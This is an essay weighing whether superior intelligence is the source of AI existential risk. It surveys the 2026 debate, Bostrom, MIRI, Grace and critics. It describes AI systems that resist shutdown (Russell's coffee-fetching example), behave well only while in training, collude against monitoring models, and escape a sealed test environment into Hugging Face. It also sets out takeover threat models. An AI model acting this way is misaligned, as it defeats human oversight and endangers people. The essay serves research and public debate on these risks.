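# Is Surpassing Human Intelligence the Real Source of Existential Threat from AI?

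## What does it mean to say that intelligence itself is the threat?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or some other disaster from which humanity never recovers. Many people who take this risk seriously attribute it to the single fact that future machines would think better than people do. Others reply that such machines are a fantasy, or that AI could cause such a disaster without becoming smarter than people.

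The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives privately admit to fears they tone down for the press (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) reported that Coxon's post had over 150 million views two days later, and complained that it was vague and offered no proof.

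Coxon and Hubinger mainly feared superintelligence, not the AI of 2026. Coxon told CNN that the frightening prospect was AI that makes itself more intelligent, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Hubinger called the risk from current models "low", according to The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026). Critics focused on superintelligence too. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, wrote that nobody knows how to build such a machine or whether it is possible, and dismissed talk of self-improving AI as "sci-fi scenarios". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that he does expect superintelligence to arrive eventually but has never seen a convincing account of how it would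 kill everybody.

Both camps cited the same event, a test that summer in which an OpenAI model broke out of its sealed environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. When CNN asked how extinction might come about, Coxon pointed to this break-in. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that it showed poor security at OpenAI, because engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The two accounts are compatible, which is partly why one break-in cannot settle an argument about machines that do not exist yet. The people arguing also mean different things by "superintelligence" and by "catastrophe".

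### The terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its future. The September debate was mostly about extinction, which is only part of this definition. Marcus asks how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human. That is a fair question, but it would also be an existential catastrophe if humanity survived as a powerless remnant. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, distinguished the two outcomes. Christiano expected people to "permanently lose control" of any superintelligence built without better alignment, and added only that most people "could die" if that happened. Conversely, a disaster could kill billions without being an existential catastrophe, if the survivors rebuilt.

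Published probabilities often blur these outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed estimates of two different outcomes side by side. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for work on AI, put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

Human-level AI is about as capable as a skilled person at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. A program that beats every grandmaster is far from superintelligent because it is superhuman only at chess. A system that found software flaws better than any security expert but could not run a business would not be superintelligent either.

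The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the word its present currency, distinguished three forms:

- Speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom imagined a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, which could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
- Collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group or individual. It does best on problems that divide into parts.
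- Quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and is vastly smarter, somewhat as people are smarter than other animals and not merely quicker.

Bostrom thought that quality superintelligence might solve problems that speed and collective superintelligence could not solve directly, but that any of the three could eventually build the others.

This blurs the line between human-level AI and superintelligence. A company might run a million copies of a human-level system at many times human speed. No single copy would outthink a skilled person, but together they might plan and invent better than any human institution, and on Bostrom's account the collective would then be superintelligent. So someone who warns that AI "no smarter than us" could take over may be picturing the same machines as someone who insists that only a superintelligence could.

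Capability is what an AI system can do, such as finding software flaws or planning a project. Power is the ability to change the world as one wants, and it depends on resources, access and authority as well as skill. In a post quoted in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), Coxon treated the two as one, predicting "superhuman systems" that would hack anything, transform any field overnight and "acquire real power and resources". Hacking is one capability, and success in every field would be superintelligence, but the claim that such systems would acquire power needs a separate argument. A child king, for example, has all the authority in the realm but is far less competent than his advisers. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), a catalogue for the research group AI Impacts, uses the boy king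 Henry VI to suggest where humans might stand among advanced AI systems. Henry's case also shows that the less able party can keep the title for a while.

Misaligned AI pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment is separate from intelligence, since a misaligned system with little intelligence can do little damage, and a highly intelligent one could in principle pursue exactly the goals its users intend. When Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence", he was worried about AI that is both superintelligent and misaligned.

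### An old idea

Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, observed in October that the September claims were nothing new. Similar claims long predate Bostrom. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper that machines were evolving and would one day be to people what people are to horses and dogs. Butler expected them to be kind masters, and attributed their rise to people's growing dependence on them as much as to any cleverness. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, cited Butler in a 1951 talk, saying that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In the journal *Science* in 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine may act too fast for people to step in, so they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want.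 In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good added the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI at an accelerating rate. Bostrom combined these ideas into one long argument, though the worries behind them were not quite the same. Turing feared that machines would outclass people, while Wiener's danger requires only speed and a badly chosen goal.

### Three readings of the thesis

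"Intelligence is the threat" can mean at least three things.

It can mean that superintelligence is necessary for AI to cause an existential catastrophe. This is a strong claim, because a single credible pathway (a chain of causes leading from AI to catastrophe) through less capable machines would refute it, even if that pathway were unlikely. Some of the firmest sceptics seem to rely on it. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that agents built on today's language models can, on their own, "become superintelligent and create existential risk". Newport expects serious but lesser harm from them, "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Anyone who rules out an existential catastrophe because AI will not become superintelligent is assuming that such a catastrophe requires superintelligence. Coxon and Newport may well agree that the danger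 would lie in superintelligence, but disagree about whether anyone can build it.

It can also mean that building superintelligence would be enough to cause catastrophe by default, unless developers first find a safeguard they now lack. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make this claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Showing that superintelligence is far off would not refute the claim, which is about what would happen if someone built it. Marcus objects that even a superintelligent machine that wanted to take over would not necessarily do so.

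The weakest version of the claim is that most of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI lies in scenarios where somebody has built superintelligence. Catastrophe could still happen in other ways, and superintelligence might turn out well. I suspect many researchers who talk about superintelligence mean something like this.

Researchers who put the risk at 10% or 20%, and not near certainty, may mean no more than this.

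A single headline figure does not show which of these claims its author accepts. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%, counting no other outcome. They might think superintelligence is 80% likely in that time and would have a one-in-eight chance of killing everyone, which is far from "sufficient by default". Or they might think it is only 12% likely but would have about a five-in-six chance of killing everyone. Hubinger's post gave the total without a breakdown.

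### The arithmetic of risk shares

The claim that most of the risk runs through superintelligence is about proportions, so it helps to work through one case. The numbers below are toys, chosen for easy sums, and nobody's forecast. Fix some period, say the rest of the century. Suppose that superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving in it, that an existential catastrophe from AI has a 10% chance if it arrives, and that the chance is 1% if it does not. Then:

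- futures with superintelligence contribute 0.5 × 10% = 5 percentage points of risk
- futures without it contribute 0.5 × 1% = 0.5 points
- the total risk is 5.5%, and the share that lies in futures with superintelligence is 5 ÷ 5.5, or about 91%

The share moves a good deal with the inputs:

| Chance of superintelligence | Chance of catastrophe with it | Chance of catastrophe without it | Total risk | Share in futures with superintelligence |
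|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 91% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 53% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 90% | 2% | 2.9% | 31% |

In the bottom row, superintelligence is close to sufficient for catastrophe, but most of the risk comes from other sources because superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive. In the top row, superintelligence accounts for the vast majority of the risk, although it is neither necessary nor sufficient for catastrophe. Someone who doubts that machines will surpass people can therefore accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about what would follow if they did, and still worry more about other pathways.

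Even a share of 91% does not show that superintelligence caused those catastrophes, only that they happen in futures where it arrives. Those futures probably differ from the rest in other ways. AI has advanced faster in them, companies have raced harder, more people have dangerous tools, and institutions rely more on machines. If terrorists in such a future wiped out humanity with a pathogen they designed using an ordinary AI model, the 91% would include that catastrophe too.

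How much risk superintelligence causes depends on how often catastrophe would have happened in those same futures if developers had stopped just short of superintelligence. If the answer is 1%, as in the other futures, superintelligence adds 9 percentage points of risk in half of all futures, which is 4.5 points overall, or 82% of the total. If those futures are dangerous anyway and the answer is 6%, superintelligence adds 4 points in half of all futures, which is 2 points overall, or a net 36% of the total. In both cases, 91% of the total risk is in futures with superintelligence.

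Net figures also may not show what causes the risk. If a superintelligence prevented every pandemic and war that would have made up the 6%, but caused the whole 10% itself, the net addition would still be 4 points. No survey of experts' overall probabilities could distinguish these cases, because the difference depends on what would have happened otherwise.

### The other pathways

What would have happened otherwise depends on the rival pathways. Three of the ten arguments that Grace and Young collected turn on AI outclassing people: highly competent agents pursue goals at odds with human welfare, a "second species" displaces humans as humans displaced other animals, or decisions pass to AI because AI decides better. Two more, the sheer size of AI's effects and the opinions of experts, are reasons for concern that describe no particular mechanism. The remaining five, with three that other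 writers have added, give this list:

- AI systems no smarter than people could seize control against people's will (a takeover) by force of numbers, speed or access to vital systems.
- People could deliberately use AI to do grave harm (misuse), for instance by developing weapons that they could not have made without it.
- A small group with AI at its command could impose a future that most other people would regard as catastrophic.
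- People could lose the skills and knowledge they need to manage without machines (enfeeblement), and be helpless when the machines fail.
- People could lose their influence over economy, state and culture as AI replaces them, with no seizure of power at all (gradual disempowerment).
- AI could speed up events until people no longer had time to make meaningful choices about them.
- Developers could give great power to systems whose inner workings they do not understand, and cause an accident on a catastrophic scale.
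- Competition could drive companies or states into dangers that none of them would choose alone.

These eight risks overlap, so they cannot simply be added up. Grace and Young warn in a footnote that their arguments often describe the same scenario in different concepts, and the same is true of several entries above. For example, competition is a reason developers might hand power to systems they do not understand, and speed is one way human-level AI might take over. Some pathways on the list may also depend on superintelligence. If terrorists used AI to design a civilisation-ending pathogen, the catastrophe would be misuse whichever system they used, but superintelligence would be unnecessary only if a human-level system could give them enough help.

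## Why would a machine smarter than people threaten their survival?

People who locate the threat in superior intelligence itself think that no list of AI's dangers could be long enough. Some dangers are easy to list, since a system might design a pathogen, shut down a power grid or manipulate an election. But a machine that learned faster and better than people could pick up skills that nobody had thought to list, so guarding only against the known dangers would not be enough.

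In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can do things their ancestors never needed to do because they can learn about unfamiliar things. A peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale swims miles below the surface, but people now fly faster than the falcon and dive deeper than the whale. A list of Stone Age skills would have included making spears but not building submarines. They also compare two newcomers to a town, one who memorises the routes to the shops and the office and another who studies a map. The first may be quicker on her own routes, but the second can drive anywhere and could even plan the streets of another town.

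Some AI researchers object that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful sense. They would rather rank systems by how quickly they learn new tasks and how many they can learn. That is close to the test Yudkowsky and Soares use, since they grant that generality comes in degrees and that nobody has a formal theory of it. By that test, a machine could beat people in many separate fields and still lack the broad ability to learn that worries them.

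If a machine did have that power, people could predict the outcome of a conflict with it but not how the conflict would unfold. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* that nobody who plays the chess program Stockfish can predict its moves, because that would take equal skill, but anyone can predict that it will win. Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, asks people to imagine the world as a larger chessboard on which machines make the better moves. *The Problem*, published by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, quotes Russell and adds that the world offers far more options than chess, and that defenders could anticipate a hundred new lines of attack and "still not have scratched the surface".

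A machine smarter than people might find methods that nobody foresaw, which is a good reason to distrust any safety plan that consists of a list of forbidden skills. Suppose a developer removed all virology from a model's training data. A narrow tool would still lack that knowledge, but a strong general learner might work it out from chemistry or persuade a virologist to help. The argument is weaker against limits on access, because even an unforeseen plan would need computers, electricity, materials and often human cooperation. Defenders can guard those without guessing the plan.

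### The four premises

A machine that could find unforeseen ways to attack people might still have no reason to do so. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, laid out the whole argument in order to look for holes in it. With the last step split in two, it runs as follows:

1. Developers will build superhuman machines as agents, meaning systems that pursue goals in the world.
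2. The agents' goals will not match human welfare.
3. The agents will be competent enough to prevail over people who resist them.
4. The future will then follow the agents' goals, to humanity's ruin.

The conclusion needs all four premises to be true, so high confidence in it is hard to justify. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Even if someone is certain to build such a machine, four equally likely premises would each need a probability of about 97%, given the ones before it, to reach that figure. At 80% each, the chance falls to 41%, which would still be an appalling risk.

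The fourth premise doesn't assume that the machine is malicious. MIRI compares humanity to crabgrass on a construction site. People depend on sunlight, water and land that a machine could use for something else, and they might build a rival machine if left alone. Factories that copied themselves fast enough could also make the planet uninhabitable through waste heat alone. Some people hope that trade would save humanity, because in economic theory even a party that is better at everything gains from trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that this argument holds only while the stronger party gains more from trade than from taking what it wants.

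Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, disputes the third premise on the grounds that intelligence is not the same as power. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world. By that definition, a more intelligent machine is better at getting its way. The criticism is fair as far as it goes, since no definition can show whether such a machine would get the resources and access that power also requires.

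### Why developers would build agents

When Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI "wants" something, they mean that it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to them, not that it has feelings (*Resources for Chapter 3*). The chess program Stockfish wants to win in this sense. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. A machine that ran an engineering project for a year would meet unforeseen setbacks, and could finish only by returning to the objective each time and finding another way to reach it. Developers who train AI to do useful work would therefore get goal-directed machines even if they didn't intend to.

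Grace thinks this argument treats several kinds of goal-directedness as one. The kind that makes most goals deadly belongs to a utility maximiser, a system that ranks every possible outcome and always takes the action with the best expected result. Physical systems can only approximate this, and some barely do. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could keep a house tidy without ever searching for strange new ways to do so. An AI that worked for Walmart might likewise plan and forecast as a good manager does, without trying to remake the universe for Walmart's benefit. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the firm in unforeseen ways, so the market may not favour AI systems that are close to utility maximisers.

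The robot is a weak counterexample, because MIRI means machines that can cope with unfamiliar settings. The Walmart manager is a better one, since it can handle surprises while staying within its role. Whether it would stay within that role depends on its training as well as its intelligence. Kraus noted in 2025 that businesses were already trying to build more autonomous agents because they might be profitable. Agents of some kind are therefore very likely, but how single-minded they would be is much less clear.

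### Why their goals might be wrong

Bostrom (2012) argued that a machine could be very intelligent without being motivated to do good. Under his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. In his best-known example, a superintelligence devotes itself to making paperclips. It could understand human ethics perfectly and not care about it. However, the thesis is only about what is possible, and it gives no reason to think a paperclip maximiser is likely, since developers do not choose goals at random.

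MIRI argues that bad goals are likely because of how companies make AI. Engineers create a modern AI system by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and they cannot read the system's goals from those numbers. Developers might choose a bad goal, a failure of "outer alignment", or choose a good one and get a system that pursues something else, a failure of "inner alignment". MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem and compares it with evolution, which selected human ancestors for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led to good nutrition until people invented junk food. Training might similarly give a machine a substitute for the intended goal that works well enough until the machine has new options.

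Kraus replies that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, run clever tests and make changes. Grace doubts that the errors would be so large. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, so that leaving out just one, such as boredom, might make the ideal future a single perfect moment repeated endlessly. Grace answers that people make this kind of mistake when they write a list from memory. A child drawing a face may leave out the nose, but image generators that learn from photographs almost never do. Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that developers need only enough control over an AI's motives and options to use its labour, including its help in making the next generation safe.

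Grace concedes that the comparison with faces fails if training produces a system that knows it is in training and behaves as its trainers want, since its real goals could then be almost anything. People disagree about whether developers would catch this in time. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one defender of MIRI's view compared the task to raising a dragon in a city. However slowly the dragon grows, what people learn from the harmless infant must work the first time on an adult that could burn the city down. A critic agreed that nobody can remove all the risk from that step, but denied that this makes failure likely. The critic argued that a machine that works in America usually works in Australia too, so a pessimist has to explain what in the new situation would defeat the old methods. The critic's best candidate was an AI already working against its developers, which would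 reveal itself only when it expected to win.

So the second premise is plausible but unproven. According to the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and the analogy with evolution shows one way that training could go wrong, but neither shows how often training would go wrong.

### Would such a machine seek power?

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is meant to explain why an agent with an odd goal would probably be harmful. Sufficiently intelligent agents with many different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because some things help with almost any goal. For example, an agent cannot pursue its goal if it no longer exists, and it can usually achieve more of that goal with more resources.

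Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, rejected such fears in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). He argued that the impulse to dominate others comes from the survival instinct that evolution gave animals, and that AI lacks this impulse because it did not evolve. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) had already conceded that artificial agents would have no human lust for power, but argued that they would still have a reason to take resources from people, because nearly all goals are easier to meet with more resources.

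In an online debate about LeCun's article, Russell gave a simple example, which *Fetch The Coffee!* reproduces. A machine gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and no reward for anything else. There is a chance *p* that a person will switch it off first, and it has a button that disables the person. Its expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. It therefore presses the button whenever *p* is above zero, with "no hatred, no desire for power" and no survival instinct.

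LeCun answered that designers would build in safeguards. Suppose fetching a coffee is worth 1 to the machine, and designers set a penalty of 0.1 for pressing the button that disables the person. With a 1% chance of being switched off, the machine gains only 0.01 by pressing the button, which is less than the penalty, so it leaves the person alone. But if the errand is worth a thousand coffees, pressing gains 10, and the same penalty no longer deters it. Designers could raise the penalty, but it would still cover only the button they knew about. General intelligence would help a machine find other ways to disable the person, and those would carry no penalty.

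*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines the idea more generally. Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events, and treats power as the range of probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent can bring about. To model ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney assigns it random values, with no prior bias toward any outcome. If one option lets the agent do everything another would and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If that option widens the range in every direction, as extra money might, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

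Real choices are seldom so neat, because most of them open some possibilities and close others. Imagine ten possible outcomes and two options. With the first, the agent can strike out any one outcome, leaving equal odds on the other nine. With the second, it can triple the weight of any one outcome, giving that one a 25% chance and each of the others about 8%. The better option depends on the agent's values:

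| Agent | Value of striking out one outcome | Value of boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Neither option simply gives an agent more power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

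An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome it wanted, so no other position would serve its goals better, whatever they were. Near-absolute power would be nearly as attractive. But in a crowded world like the present one, where no agent can hope for that much power and trying to get it is dangerous, instrumental convergence may predict very little. The argument therefore relies on superior intelligence in two ways. It would put near-absolute power within reach, which would give agents with very different goals a reason to start a struggle for control, and it would help a machine win that struggle.

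All this concerns agents with random goals, and Tarsney does not argue that real ones would resemble them. Training might produce agents that are averse to power, or agents that care only about the near future. Grace notes that someone intent on winning a timed chess game has no reason to stop and gather resources for better play. The earlier mathematical work does not help much either. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, identifies five problems with the leading theorems. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the wider argument deserves, but points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be ample cause for worry.

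### Intelligence without goals

If the danger comes from an agent's goals, developers could try to build intelligence without goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who takes the danger seriously (CBS News, *“We're racing towards huge dangers,” AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, 2026), has proposed this. His "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with honest probabilities, but would have no aims of its own. It could help researchers, or act as a guardrail by estimating whether another system's proposed action would do harm.

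Yudkowsky and Soares would doubt that a machine without long-term goals could be superintelligent. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, their book assumes, with little argument, that nobody can soon build superintelligence without also giving it the power to develop and pursue such goals. MIRI comes closest to defending this assumption with its point about long problems. To answer a very hard question, a system must choose lines of inquiry, notice dead ends and try again, and it may pick up an agent's habits along the way. But deciding what to think about next is different from acting on the world to get a better answer, and a system could work persistently on a proof without trying to stop anyone from switching it off.

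The practical objection seems stronger to me. Tarsney describes how people can turn a language model into an agent. A user supplies an objective, the model writes a plan, and a surrounding program carries out the plan and feeds the results back to the model. Anyone with access to a Scientist AI could try this with it. Bengio's design also doesn't stop a rival company from building agents directly.

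### Overseers who cannot follow

Flawed goals would matter less if people could spot them and correct the machine. A common way to train today's models is to have people rate their outputs, which works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023, in a passage that MIRI quotes, that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us".

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, finds the same assumption in political theory. Central banks and courts know more than most voters, but legislatures can still monitor them, judge their record and take back their powers. Rost imagines a superintelligence with limited official authority and tests it against six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct it or shut it down, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience. Rost finds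 structural failures in four of them. Better institutions might fix the failures in scope and resilience, but they could not enable citizens to understand reasons that are beyond them, or prevent domination where the gap in ability is permanent.

Rost also finds that checks which normally work independently begin to fail together, because they all depend on the same human ability to oversee the machine. An auditor may catch what a court misses, but if neither can follow the machine's reasoning, a single deception could fool both.

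But checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A mediocre chess player can recognise checkmate, and a proof-checking program can confirm a proof that no person could have found. Checking is harder for plans whose consequences take years to appear, and people may find out too late that they approved a bad one. Kraus suggests that overseers could also use cheap, fast language models to read a stronger system's memory, outputs and emails for signs of malice. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those monitors on their side, and that the machines might collude. Kraus answers that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent widespread collusion.

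### Freedom to act

Even a hostile superintelligence could harm people only if it could affect the world. MIRI grants that people could bury one deep underground with no network connection or human contact, but adds that it would then be useless. Companies build AI to affect the world, and they give it the access it needs to do so.

There are many options between burying a system and giving it complete freedom, though. A laboratory could let a system design drugs without letting it order materials, and a company could guard its models more closely against theft. Such limits take time and money, and a competitor might skip them. But because they are possible, superior intelligence alone is not enough for catastrophe. In the misaligned-agent argument, the machine must also have goals that conflict with human welfare and enough freedom to act on them. MIRI blames intelligence because it changes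 what those other two conditions lead to. A machine that resists interference may be only a nuisance while it is less intelligent than people, but becomes "an enormous problem" once it is smarter.

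## How much power does greater intelligence bring?

People who expect a smarter machine to overpower humanity often point to what humanity did to other animals. Grace and Young call this the second species argument and set it out in four steps:

1. People dominate other animals mainly because they think and coordinate better.
2. If another "species" appeared that was better at both, it would dominate people in the same way.
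3. Advanced AI would in effect be such a species.
4. So AI would dominate people.

Bostrom, Russell and Carlsmith have all favourably discussed the argument that greater intelligence brings greater power. An orangutan, for example, is much stronger than a person, but people decide how much forest it gets to live in. Grace and Young ask whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans.

The argument is stronger than comparisons with chess programs in one way, since it describes domination that really happened, by a species with weak bodies and clever minds. But its first step is open to doubt, because humans may not owe their dominance to individual cleverness.

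### Brains or culture

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes most of humanity's success to accumulated culture. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for generations. They had been eating nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha knew how to make safe. The explorers were intelligent, but they didn't know the method and ate the fern without preparing it properly. Henrich argues that people inherit thousands of such methods, improve a few of them and pass them on, often without knowing why they work.

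Experiments with apes support the same conclusion. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same problems to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on problems of space, quantity and cause, but the children were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. Culture even altered human bodies, according to *Limits to Learning*. People evolved weaker muscles once tools did the heavy work, and more visible whites of the eyes, which let a learner see where an expert was looking.

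The timing of humanity's rise also counts against raw brainpower as the main source of its power. If *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and farming about 12,000, people spent 96% of their history with much the same brains and only a small fraction of their present power. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) makes a similar point about genius. Archimedes was probably as able as Einstein, but he could not have discovered relativity, because he had no algebraic notation, no long record of planetary observations and none of the nineteenth-century measurements of light that prompted the theory.

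This weakens the first step of the second species argument, but does little to reduce the concern about AI. Language models learn from a large share of everything people have written, so a new AI system starts with nearly all the knowledge Archimedes lacked. Developers can also copy whatever one system learns into a million others, which no human teacher can do. If people rule the planet because they store and share knowledge well, machines that do so better could plausibly take over from them.

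Some knowledge is harder to inherit because nobody can write it down. Noah Smith, on the economics blog Noahpinion, gives the example of the German firm Zeiss, which makes extraordinarily smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines. Its method consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees, many of whom don't realise they are using them. Smith expects AI to learn such tricks from cameras and sensors on the factory floor, but somebody would first have to give it that access by installing the sensors.

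### Beetles, companies and colonies

Across most of natural history, intelligence seems to have brought little power over other species. Grace and Young point out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. The spread of land plants in the Late Devonian period changed the atmosphere and probably helped to wipe out about three quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants.

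Defenders of the argument can reply that human intelligence crossed a threshold that other animals' did not. An elephant's intelligence helps it find water, but does not let it build anything that changes its position in the world. Once a species can invent tools and use them to make better tools, its power grows quickly. This fits the evidence about elephants, beetles and people. But people have already crossed this threshold, so the argument requires a second one, above human intelligence, that would leave people as helpless as elephants are now if AI crossed it. Comparisons among animals cannot show whether that second threshold exists.

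Companies are a closer comparison. An aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner that no individual could, but people have mostly kept companies under control. Grace and Young suggest that people could also control AI systems by tracking how trustworthy they are and making them compete for customers. But companies are made of people, who can resign, leak documents or testify in court. A company staffed entirely by machines would lack that check, and customers can only reward honest systems if they can tell which ones are honest.

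Grace and Young also note that powerful countries rarely wipe out weaker ones, and that most colonies eventually became independent. This history is better evidence against extinction than against a permanent loss of control. It is also a poor test of what superior intelligence can do, because the colonisers were no cleverer than the people they ruled. They had better ships and weapons, which the colonised could learn to use, and they usually wanted local labour. A superintelligence might keep its lead permanently and have no use for human workers. So colonial history is mainly evidence that technology and organisation can bring domination without any difference in intelligence.

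### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to describe AI as a second species. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They argue that AI's effects depend on power, not intelligence, and that people get their power from their tools. Since AI is another tool, they would compare an AI system with a person using AI, and they see no useful sense in which the system alone is more intelligent.

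The distinction between capability and power is sound. A brilliant prisoner may understand the prison better than its governor does and still be unable to open the door. Luuk turns the distinction into a formula, which scores intelligence (*I*), knowledge (*K*) and control (*C*) from 0 to 1, where control means the actions a system is able and permitted to take:

competence = *IKC* + *KC* + *C*

The first term is what a system achieves by discovering things, the second what it achieves by following known procedures, and the third what it can do through authority alone. A system with *I* = 0.5, *K* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.2 scores 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.35. Doubling its intelligence raises the score only to 0.40, while doubling its control raises it to 0.70.

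Luuk offers the formula as an accounting device and does not claim that it measures anything real. The formula gives control the greatest weight because Luuk built it that way. It also holds control fixed while intelligence rises, but people who fear superintelligence expect it to use its intelligence to gain control, as a clever prisoner might talk a guard into opening the door.

The claim about people and their tools is weaker. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that it is true by definition, because it credits every improvement in AI to the human who uses it. The paper uses chess as an example. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted contests between teams of one person and one computer, and in 2017 he still argued that such teams beat the strongest computer alone. The paper estimates that the human partner had become useless around 2013.

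Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess, where they think machines win through speed, but they expect few other tasks to resemble it. In forecasting elections, for instance, chance sets a limit on accuracy that they think good human forecasters have nearly reached. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The critic answered with several results:

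- Programs that predict the shapes of proteins had stalled at about 40% accuracy before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%.
- Language models had overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting, and one projection had them matching the best human forecasters by mid-2027.
- In a 2025 study, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in most one-on-one debates when it had personal details about its audience.

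The last two results do not refute the predictions, because AI only matched the best forecasters, and listeners lose nothing by changing sides in a debate. The protein result is more damaging to the general argument because it shows that a plateau in human performance can look like a natural limit until something performs better.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has observed that the most powerful people in the world are seldom the cleverest. The critic's answer was that these people hire physicists and engineers, and so use more intelligence than they have, and that a machine could likewise hire people or other machines. But it would need money and a way to pay them, so hiring is clearer evidence that power gives access to intelligence than that intelligence leads to power.

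In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their central claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, saying that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, in laws, organisations and infrastructure, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They gave this as their reason for having paid little attention to the intelligence explosion. In a footnote they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI did learn to improve itself. They planned to finish a book developing the argument in late 2026.

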